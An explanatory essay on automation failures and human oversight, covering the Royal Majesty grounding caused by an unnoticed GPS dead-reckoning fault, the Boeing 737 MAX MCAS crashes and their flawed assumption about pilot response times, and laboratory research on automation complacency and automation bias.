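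A second alarm was supposed to sound if the ship was more than 200 metres off its planned track. But it measured the distance from the track to the position the receiver reported. The autopilot was steering to keep that distance small, so the alarm was unlikely to sound even if the ship itself was far off track.

The receiver did give its own warnings. It chirped for about a second, at the volume of a wristwatch alarm, and then displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant it had no valid satellite solution. The letters were small, and the receiver stood on a chart table behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the main console, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995). It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

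Earlier GPS trouble had given the officers a misleading idea of what a failure would look like. Weak or obstructed signals sometimes made the calculated position jump, which made the map on the display move erratically and usually set off the position alarm. A complete loss of signal did neither, because it led to smooth dead reckoning. The NTSB suggested that the officers had come to rely on the backup alarm instead of the letters on the receiver. They had also seen those letters many times during brief interruptions and may have learned to ignore them.

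The depth alarm used an echo sounder to measure the water under the keel, so the receiver's error did not affect it. Officers normally set it to 3 metres at sea and to 0 in harbour, where it would otherwise sound constantly. On this voyage it was still at 0. At 3 metres it would have sounded several times before the grounding, perhaps as much as 40 minutes before. The officers could also have pressed a button to display the depth on the main console.

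### Position checks that repeated the same error

The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and they did so by copying the coordinates from the GPS receiver. On several visits to the bridge, the master saw that the plotted points matched the planned track and the electronic map, which used the same receiver.

These checks could catch a plotting mistake or an autopilot that failed to follow its track, but not a false position. The plotted point would fall on the track whether or not the receiver was right. The hourly plot was no better a test of the receiver than the clinic caretaker's daily reading was of the misplaced thermostat.

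Another output from the same receiver did reveal the fault. An automatic logger at the back of the bridge recorded course and speed from the GPS. After 13:12 it recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots (nautical miles an hour) and a course that alternated between 197° and 0°, while the ship was steering about 336°. Investigators later used this record to establish when the signal failed. The officers' hourly plots used the one output that still looked normal. A check can therefore be useful even if it shares a source with the thing it checks, provided that the failure affects the two outputs differently.

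### The independent evidence

Several other sources could have shown the officers that they were off course, most of them in the last few hours.

| Evidence | What it indicated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C, a receiver using land-based radio stations | The ship's true position | The officers did not compare it with the GPS effectively |
| Radar target, 18:45 to 19:20 | Probably the AR buoy, which marked a wreck | The chief officer took it for the BA buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes |
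| Yellow light and high red lights, from about 20:30 | The red lights were on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing |
| Radio calls from fishing boats, from 20:42 | A cruise ship was about 16 miles west of the lanes | Nobody on the ship responded to the warning |
| No sign of the BB buoy, the next in the lanes | The ship was not in the lanes | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
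| Blue and white water ahead, shortly after 22:10 | Shallow water | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, with the Loran-C position to the south-east. But at the average rate of drift, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then, with the Loran-C position to the west. The NTSB found no evidence that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and the receiver showed the correct position after the grounding. The Board concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the receivers, but did not explain the chief officer's figures. The second officer said he treated the Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not use it to verify the GPS, so he would consult it only if he already knew the GPS had failed.

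It was at least partly bad luck that a radar target appeared at about the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the BA buoy. He could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and he thought the GPS and the map made that unnecessary. The radar echo was independent evidence that some object was there, but he used the GPS to decide which object it was. The target was actually the AR buoy, which lay about 17 miles west of the planned track. The ship passed about 1.5 miles east of the buoy, so the ship was about 15.5 miles off its track, which is close to what 30 hours of drift at the average rate would produce.

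The master had asked for the right kind of evidence. He asked the chief officer three times about the BA buoy and the second officer twice about the BB buoy. But the chief officer did not mention that he had never seen the BA buoy visually, and the second officer's report was false. The second officer explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. The master therefore received two confirmations that seemed independent but both depended on the GPS. He cited the buoy reports as one reason for not checking the position himself.

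The fishermen were right about the ship's position, but they spoke mostly to each other in Portuguese. Their calls in English addressed a "cruise boat", gave its coordinates and did not mention danger. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer was listening. It judged that it would have been reasonable for him to ignore the calls, partly because the coordinates, though correct, were about 17 miles from where he thought the ship was.

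He had less excuse for ignoring the lookouts. He was using one radar, set to a range of 6 miles. If he had changed it to 12 miles when the lookouts reported the red lights, he would have seen Nantucket and noticed that the radar picture did not match the map.

### Overreliance and bridge design

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. The Board also cited the cruise line's failure to train its officers, deficiencies in the design of the equipment and in the procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

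The case against the officers is strong. They knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, and they had a working Loran-C receiver. The written guide on the bridge required them to call the master if they did not sight a navigation mark when expected. The NTSB concluded that ordinary good watchkeeping near land would have prevented the grounding, even after a day of undetected drift.

But the NTSB also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if its automation had been properly designed for the people using it. The main console did not show that the receiver had changed mode. A loud external alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. None of them had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and the second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks before the accident. He had received three weeks of on-the-job training, with no test of how well he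 understood the system. Company rules required a position check at least every 30 minutes but did not require officers to compare the GPS with anything else.

STN Atlas warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision too as the next stage of development. Bainbridge had a similar criticism of supervisory control, and the NTSB cited laboratory experiments that also found people to be poor monitors of automation. The ship had sailed for three years with a GPS that was usually accurate, and the NTSB thought this might have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position.

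*A WBA of the Royal Majesty Accident* (Husemann, Ladkin and colleagues, 2003), a draft analysis based on the NTSB report, contains a graph linking events to the conditions without which they would not have happened. The graph includes failures by the crew, the depth alarm setting and the mismatch between the two devices. Such a graph can show that several causes were necessary, but not how much blame each deserves.

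In the open ocean, no buoys or coastal lights contradicted the display, so the system's design largely explains why the error went unnoticed through the first day. Near Nantucket, the officers had plenty of contrary evidence, so their conduct explains more of the failure there. Even then, the display influenced how they interpreted what they saw.

### What changed afterwards

The cruise line replaced the GPS receiver with one that had no dead-reckoning mode and sent blank position fields when it lost the satellites. The NTSB expected the blank fields to set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. STN Atlas updated its interfaces and took steps to exclude receivers capable of dead reckoning from its navigation systems.

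The NTSB recommended that autopilots compare several independent position receivers and that alarms continue until somebody turns them off. It also wanted a failure modes and effects analysis of each finished installation, in which engineers consider how every component could fail and what would happen next. The Board thought such an analysis would probably have revealed the problem on the Royal Majesty. That is plausible, but the engineers would have needed to know how both companies' devices behaved.

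The NTSB also asked the National Marine Electronics Association for an explicit way to mark dead-reckoning positions, and the format now has one. The documentation for GPSD, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, lists a mode field added in version 2.3 of the format, with "E" for an estimated position. It attributes the field to the needs of the US Federal Aviation Administration, so the grounding may not have been the reason for the change. According to *NMEA-0183 message*, a guide to the format from the GPS manufacturer Trimble, the status field also changes to "not valid" in this mode. A receiver can now report dead reckoning in two fields, but a connected device still has to read at least one of them.

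The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, addressed some of these problems before the NTSB finished its report. IMO's *Adoption of New Amended Performance Standards* (1996) called for each part of an integrated bridge to report whether its essential information was valid, and for the bridge to be able to use those reports. It also called for an alternative source of essential information and a documented failure analysis. IMO's *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Integrated Navigation Systems (INS)* (2007) went further, stating that a system should not steer automatically by data it cannot verify and should compare at least two independent sources "if available".

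How much this protects a ship depends on what counts as independent. Two GPS receivers with separate antennas would have revealed the Royal Majesty's broken connection, but both would fail if something blocked the satellite signals. The IMO was still working on such problems in 2026. InterManager's *IMO Sub Committee on Navigation Communications and Search and Rescue* (2026) lists agenda items on standards for receivers that monitor the integrity of their own data and for R-mode, which uses land-based radio signals to find a ship's position.

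Training changed more slowly. The NTSB asked the US Coast Guard to propose international training requirements for officers on ships with integrated bridges. The Coast Guard refused, saying nothing indicated that the existing standards were inadequate. In July 2006 the cruise ship Crown Princess heeled over by about 24° off Florida after its officers mishandled an integrated navigation system, injuring 298 people. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2008) named inadequate training in such systems as a contributing cause and noted that the training was still not mandatory. The Board again asked the Coast Guard to propose requiring it, with one of the Board's five members dissenting.

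## Boeing 737 MAX: a design that assumed how pilots would react

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. On both flights, false readings from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an MCAS error in about four seconds, and it relied on that response when deciding how much protection the system needed.

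### How MCAS worked

A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose in two ways. Moving the control column tilts the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). Trim switches on the control wheel tilt the stabiliser itself, so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. If the nose rises too far, the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) becomes so large that the wing stalls and loses lift.

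The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation of 737, the NG. Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. It added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counteract this. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which the agency published in September 2019, the original software worked as follows:

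1. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. It compared the measured angle of attack with a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. If the angle was above the threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they finished, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

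When the angle of attack really is too high, lowering the nose reduces it and the cycle ends. But if a sensor is stuck at a high reading, lowering the nose doesn't change the reading, and the cycle can repeat for the rest of the flight.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on each flight, alternating between the two, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The software did not compare the two readings, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

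### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres that airline pilots do not normally fly, and limited each movement of the stabiliser to 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

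After this change, pilots reassessed the danger in a simulator, and Boeing kept its earlier hazard rating. But the written safety analysis still covered only the high-speed version, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the analysis. The company told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the expanded range many times and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. The panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the new version.

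Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because the company had already used it on a military tanker. The tanker's version took readings from at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the column. The 737 MAX's designers, like the Therac-25's, reused a function without its original protections.

### Where the four seconds came from

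Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS error as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the stabiliser keeps moving when nobody has told it to. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, and then trim the aircraft with a hand-operated wheel. Boeing told the NTSB that its safety assessment included four assumptions:

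- Pilots will readily recognise an unintended movement and can counteract it by using the flight controls in the normal way.
- Doing so will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to reduce any heavy force on the column, for example by re-trimming.
- Pilots will follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules. The third assumption came from the FAA's guide to flight testing.

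The response time also came from guidance on test flights. When test pilots deliberately cause a malfunction, the FAA has them wait before correcting it, because an ordinary pilot would respond more slowly. The pilots often allow one second for recognising the problem and three for reacting. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced the three seconds to July 1968 guidance on autopilots, written when crews watched the autopilot constantly. It found no studies supporting either figure. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

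Manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test pilots into an assumption about airline pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. Under the original limit, a single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees however long the pilot waited. Under the new one, it could continue for about nine seconds, so the pilot's speed mattered much more.

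The panel had good reasons to doubt the four-second assumption. A test pilot knows which fault is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. FAA studies of general aviation pilots found that some took many seconds, or even minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance allowed, even for events they expected.

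Boeing had its own evidence that pilots could react more slowly than it assumed. In 2012 two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser in a simulator during a tight turn. One responded in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked colleagues whether they should assume some pilots would be too slow and rate the failure as catastrophic. Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that it told the FAA, and no specific rule required it to. Two pilots are too few to show how common slow responses are, but even a professional test pilot had exceeded the assumed time.

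### How the assumption set the hazard rating

Aircraft designers rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, based on its worst expected effect. The rating determines how unlikely they must make the failure and how much redundancy the system needs. Under the FAA's fail-safe principles, no single failure should lead to a catastrophe.

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might increase the crew's workload or make the aircraft harder to control. According to the NTSB, this rating depended on the pilots responding in time. Because the rating was not severe enough to require a second sensor, as the House committee notes, the pilots were in effect the backup for the sensor.

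For more extreme manoeuvres, Boeing rated the failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷. It multiplied the probability of a system failure by the probability that the aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre, which it took to be 10⁻³. The failure itself could then have a probability of 10⁻⁴:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for showing that a system was safe. The calculation also does not show that MCAS is safe in ordinary flight, where a faulty sensor can activate it just as easily.

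Some Boeing engineers questioned the design. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated MCAS activations, another asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague doubted that it was, except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up badly out of trim. Someone else wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if its sensor data were faulty.

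Boeing decided at a review meeting that no redesign was necessary. It reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each. The engineers had examined the danger of repeated activation, but they dismissed it by assuming the pilot response they needed to test.

### What the simulator tests left out

To test the pilots' response, Boeing made the simulator's stabiliser move as fast and for as long as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it had focused on the response to MCAS whatever the underlying cause, so it tested only the response to the stabiliser's movement and did not simulate a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

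A sensor that reads too high also activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. It makes the airspeed and altitude displays on one side of the cockpit disagree with those on the other, which triggers further alerts. Pilots have separate checklists for unreliable airspeed and for disagreeing altitudes, so they have to decide which problem to deal with first. In the simulator, pilots faced only the problem Boeing wanted them to solve, without these other warnings.

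The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had carried over from earlier aircraft its assumptions about how crews respond to false angle-of-attack readings, without formally validating them for the MAX. On the MAX, a false reading could also trigger MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing had analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Because it already considered that combination catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it missed the new danger from a single false reading.

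The simulator that the panel tried also did not reproduce the force pilots would need to turn the real aircraft's trim wheel by hand. That force increases with speed and with the distance the stabiliser has moved.

### What the crews faced

The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had also activated MCAS on its previous flight, with different pilots. On all three flights, the stick shaker activated and the speed and altitude displays disagreed.

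| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| MCAS activations | Several | More than 20 | Four |
| Crew's response | Disconnected the electric trim after several activations | Countered each activation with the trim switches, but not fully at the end | Disconnected the electric trim after the second activation, then apparently reconnected it |
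| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew found the right response only after several activations. The captain disconnected the electric trim, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed.

After MCAS activated a second time, the crew of flight 610 extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, but it started again when the crew retracted them. Pilots who knew this would have had a reason to leave the flaps extended. Indonesian investigators, cited by the House committee, found in a simulator that the column became "too heavy" to move after only two uncorrected activations.

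The Ethiopian captain only partly corrected the first MCAS activation but fully countered the second. The crew then used the cutout switches, as Boeing had expected, but without first returning the aircraft to trim. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that someone had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft began its final dive.

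### An assumption the pilots could not examine

These crews were working hard to control their aircraft, so automation complacency does not explain how they behaved. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew what "DR" meant and had a second position receiver to consult, but the Lion Air pilots could not question Boeing's assumption about how they would respond to MCAS, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

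The House committee attributes this largely to the cost of training. One of Boeing's main goals was to let existing 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser automatically, because they feared that presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the manual, on the same day that managers approved the more powerful version. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.

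Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without adding unnecessary detail. This makes some sense, since pilots can't learn every function of an airliner's software, but Boeing was relying on them to recognise an MCAS failure within seconds. The Indonesian investigators thought that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the speed trim system.

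Nine days after the Lion Air crash, and before the Ethiopian one, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down movements. It told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches set for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash shows that telling pilots about the fault did not guarantee the response the designers had assumed.

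The FAA was better placed than the pilots to question the assumption, but it did not fully understand MCAS either. Information about the system was scattered across several documents and reached separate groups of officials. The FAA had also delegated much of its certification work to a unit of about 1,500 people inside Boeing. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw that unit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

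### Maintenance and crew performance

Maintenance failures also contributed to the Lion Air crash. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor had been installed before the previous flight. The report of that flight's problems was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault. South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the investigators concluded Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft, and that 31 pages were missing from its October maintenance logs. Better maintenance could have prevented this accident, but another sensor might still have failed on another aircraft. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement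 or adjustment.

Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian crew. Ethiopia's final report placed most of the responsibility on the aircraft, and both the American and French investigation agencies objected. The NTSB (2023) said the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, it also disputed that MCAS alone had made the aircraft unrecoverable, pointing to the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thought Boeing deserved the criticism it received but that "the other half of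 the equation" needed proper investigation, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react was meant to hold for every crew that flew the aircraft. The earlier Lion Air crew's safe landing supports the view that pilots could survive the fault, but if other crews were less well prepared, that is also evidence against the assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that US airlines hire only pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries have no such requirement. Boeing had also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on the 737 NG, yet some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the Ethiopian first officer had gone directly to the MAX as a new pilot.

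Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied, but no "noncompliances". The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which parts of a modified aircraft needed new approval. But a manufacturer could follow the guidance and still build an unsafe aircraft if the assumptions in the guidance were wrong.

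### What changed after the accidents

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and agreed to describe it in the pilots' manuals. These changes made safety depend less on how quickly pilots responded. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second.

The NTSB was also concerned about other aircraft, because the FAA's guidance allowed their manufacturers to make the same assumptions. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider every alert that a failure might set off, and to develop tested methods for checking how pilots would respond. It also wanted cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent when several alerts appear together.

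The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers justify the response time they assume for each failure and test what happens when pilots do not respond as expected. Methods that model the operator as part of the system can help identify cases where pilots may not respond as expected. The panel also urged the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on crew action, in case it could be catastrophic.

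The panel also asked the FAA to finish updating its main rule on system safety, which an advisory group had proposed revising in 2001. The FAA adopted the new rule in August 2024. It explicitly forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, and requires systems to give crews the information they need to respond in time. But it does not set a standard response time, and the ban applies only to conditions the safety assessment classes as catastrophic. That classification can still depend on what the manufacturer expects pilots to do. If Boeing had still rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", the ban would not have required a second sensor.

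## The laboratory experiments on automation complacency

An accident happens once, so investigators cannot tell whether the officers of the Royal Majesty were unusually careless or whether most people in their place would have missed the same signs. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by giving many people the same task, making the automation fail and counting how many notice. They started doing this in the late 1980s, more than ten years after aviation incident reports had made complacency a familiar explanation for accidents.

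In one of the first experiments, described in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch a simulated air traffic control display, with or without an automated aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. They found no reliable sign that having the aid made people worse at catching the conflicts. But the participants had only one task, while a pilot or a ship's officer usually has several.

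### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people more work. Forty people took part in two experiments, each with four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation that ran on a desktop computer. In the main experiment, participants had three tasks at the same time:

- They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred.
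- They switched pumps on and off to keep fuel tanks at the right level.
- They supervised an automated monitor that watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. If the monitor missed a malfunction, the participant had to notice it and respond.

The monitor's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, this stayed constant at either 87.5% or 56.25%. For others, it switched between the two levels every 10 minutes.

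Participants whose monitor had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor varied in reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, engine monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that the failures were easy to see, and that people missed them in the first experiment because they were also attending to the joystick and the pumps. It may also explain why Thackray and Touchstone found no such effect.

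The constant group included people whose monitor was consistently poor, missing seven of every sixteen malfunctions, so the result does not simply mean that people relax when a machine is good. It also seems to matter that the machine behaved the same way for half an hour, perhaps because a change in its behaviour reminds people that it can fail.

Even the better automated monitor missed one malfunction in eight, a rate no airline would accept in a warning system. The participants also had many chances to learn that it was unreliable, whereas people who supervise real automation may go months without seeing it fail.

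### A single failure, and experienced operators

Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to those conditions in 1996 by making the automated monitor fail only once in a session. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks caught the failure. The experiment yielded only one observation per person, so it cannot distinguish people who are always attentive from people who happened to look at the right moment. Still, it shows that a large share of people can miss a rare failure even when they know that their job includes watching for it.

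Parasuraman and Manzey's review covers studies of pilots and air traffic controllers, who have professional habits that might protect them from complacency, unlike students and other volunteers. In a flight simulation, pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions when an automated system was watching the engines than when they watched the instruments themselves. Controllers who had an aid for predicting conflicts did better than unaided controllers as long as the aid worked, but worse when it failed to point out a conflict.

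The controllers' results show why an organisation might not notice the problem. If the aid nearly always works, average performance improves, and managers see the improvement in their records. The worse performance appears only in the rare cases where the aid fails, and an organisation may have too few of those to measure it.

### Looking without noticing

Researchers have used eye tracking to find out what people were looking at when they missed a failure. In the study of controllers, those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who found it. This supports the idea that people with a dependable aid move their attention elsewhere, with evidence other than the missed failure itself.

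Putting an automated task where the operator is already looking does not ensure that the operator will notice when the automation fails. In one version of the three-task simulation, researchers superimposed the engine gauges on the tracking display, so that participants had the gauges in view whenever they used the joystick. They still missed failures of the automated monitor. Bainbridge had similarly observed that plant operators wrote down readings without noticing what they were. Designers can control where a display is and, to some extent, where people look, but neither guarantees that anyone is thinking about the gauge.

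People's reported trust in a machine does not predict well how closely they monitor it, even though the word "complacency" makes the problem sound like an attitude. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor way for an organisation to find its complacent operators.

### Following an aid against better evidence

In the experiments described so far, the automation failed by staying silent, which can lead only to omission errors. An aid that gives wrong advice can lead to commission errors too. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment on both kinds of error that she ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They published it in 1999.

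Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They tracked a target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and responded when any of four gauges went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

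There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong directions on another six.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | Missed 2.44 on average | Missed 0.18 on average |
| 6 events with wrong directions from the aid | Followed the directions 3.92 times on average | Received no directions |
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
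| All 100 events | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

The aided group missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 3% for the group that had no aid. The aided group also made commission errors, following the aid on 65% of the occasions when it was wrong. (Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives this figure as 65% of participants, not occasions.) Of the 39 people in the analysis, all but one followed at least one wrong direction, and nine followed all six.

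The aid was still worth having, since the students who used it did better overall. But their supervision added almost nothing to the average score. They scored 88.67, and a person who obeyed the aid every time would have scored 88. They corrected between five and six of its twelve errors but made about five errors of their own on events where the aid was right.

Skitka's participants underestimated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they made similar guesses about how often its directions were correct. People can evidently believe that a machine is wrong one time in five and still act on what it tells them. Participants who thought the aid often gave wrong directions made fewer errors. The correlations were −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors, although the text of Skitka's report describes the relationship backwards.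 Beliefs about the machine may therefore influence errors somewhat, but the correlations are too weak to predict who will miss a failure.

Many workplaces rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested whether a second person helps, using 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to monitor and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions, and having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either number. If half of all operators miss a rare failure, two operators would both miss it only a quarter of the time if they watched independently. But they are not independent, because they share a display and an aid, and each may expect the other to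 be checking.

The same experiment compared several ways of getting people to check. Neither telling participants that they must verify every direction nor adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen message had a significant effect. A third group received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but missed as many unannounced events. A plausible reason is that a wrong direction prompts the operator to look at something, while an unannounced event gives no prompt. Other researchers have tried letting trainees experience automation failures instead of only hearing about them.

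### Does more automation make failures worse?

The degree of automation (DOA) is how much of a task a machine takes over. It might only highlight a problem, or it might also choose a response and carry it out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the view that a higher DOA makes failures harder to deal with. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

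Their evidence is an earlier meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 studies. When more of the work was automated, people performed better and had less to do as long as the system functioned, but they knew less about what it was doing and performed worse when it failed. The study of air traffic controllers found this pattern when an aid was present, and the meta-analysis extends it to how much the aid does.

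Nearly all of the 18 studies took place in laboratories. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same pattern among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power scenario, where a computer helped crews carry out test procedures. They compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation and found no loss of performance as automation increased. By their measure, the operators' situation awareness improved. They concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

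Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant did not close while the computer helping the crew kept working. Good assistance may well help people cope with a broken valve, but that does not show what happens when the assistance itself is wrong. They also object that each condition had only eight crews, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the questions in the awareness test were about which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more detached from the process as automation increased.

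The point about the valve is convincing, and it matters particularly for inherited assumptions because on the Royal Majesty, and in the clinic with the misplaced thermostat, the automation itself had gone wrong. But an experiment that fails to refute the lumberjack effect does not confirm it, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its application to real workplaces remains an open question.

### The charge of circular reasoning

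Some safety researchers think that complacency explains nothing. *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015) summarises a 2004 argument by Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who called complacency a "folk model", a common-sense label that people mistake for a scientific explanation. They made the same complaint about situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you. An investigator might say that an operator missed an alarm because of complacency, then cite the missed alarm as evidence of the complacency. This explanation is circular, and it leaves out why the operator's attention was elsewhere.

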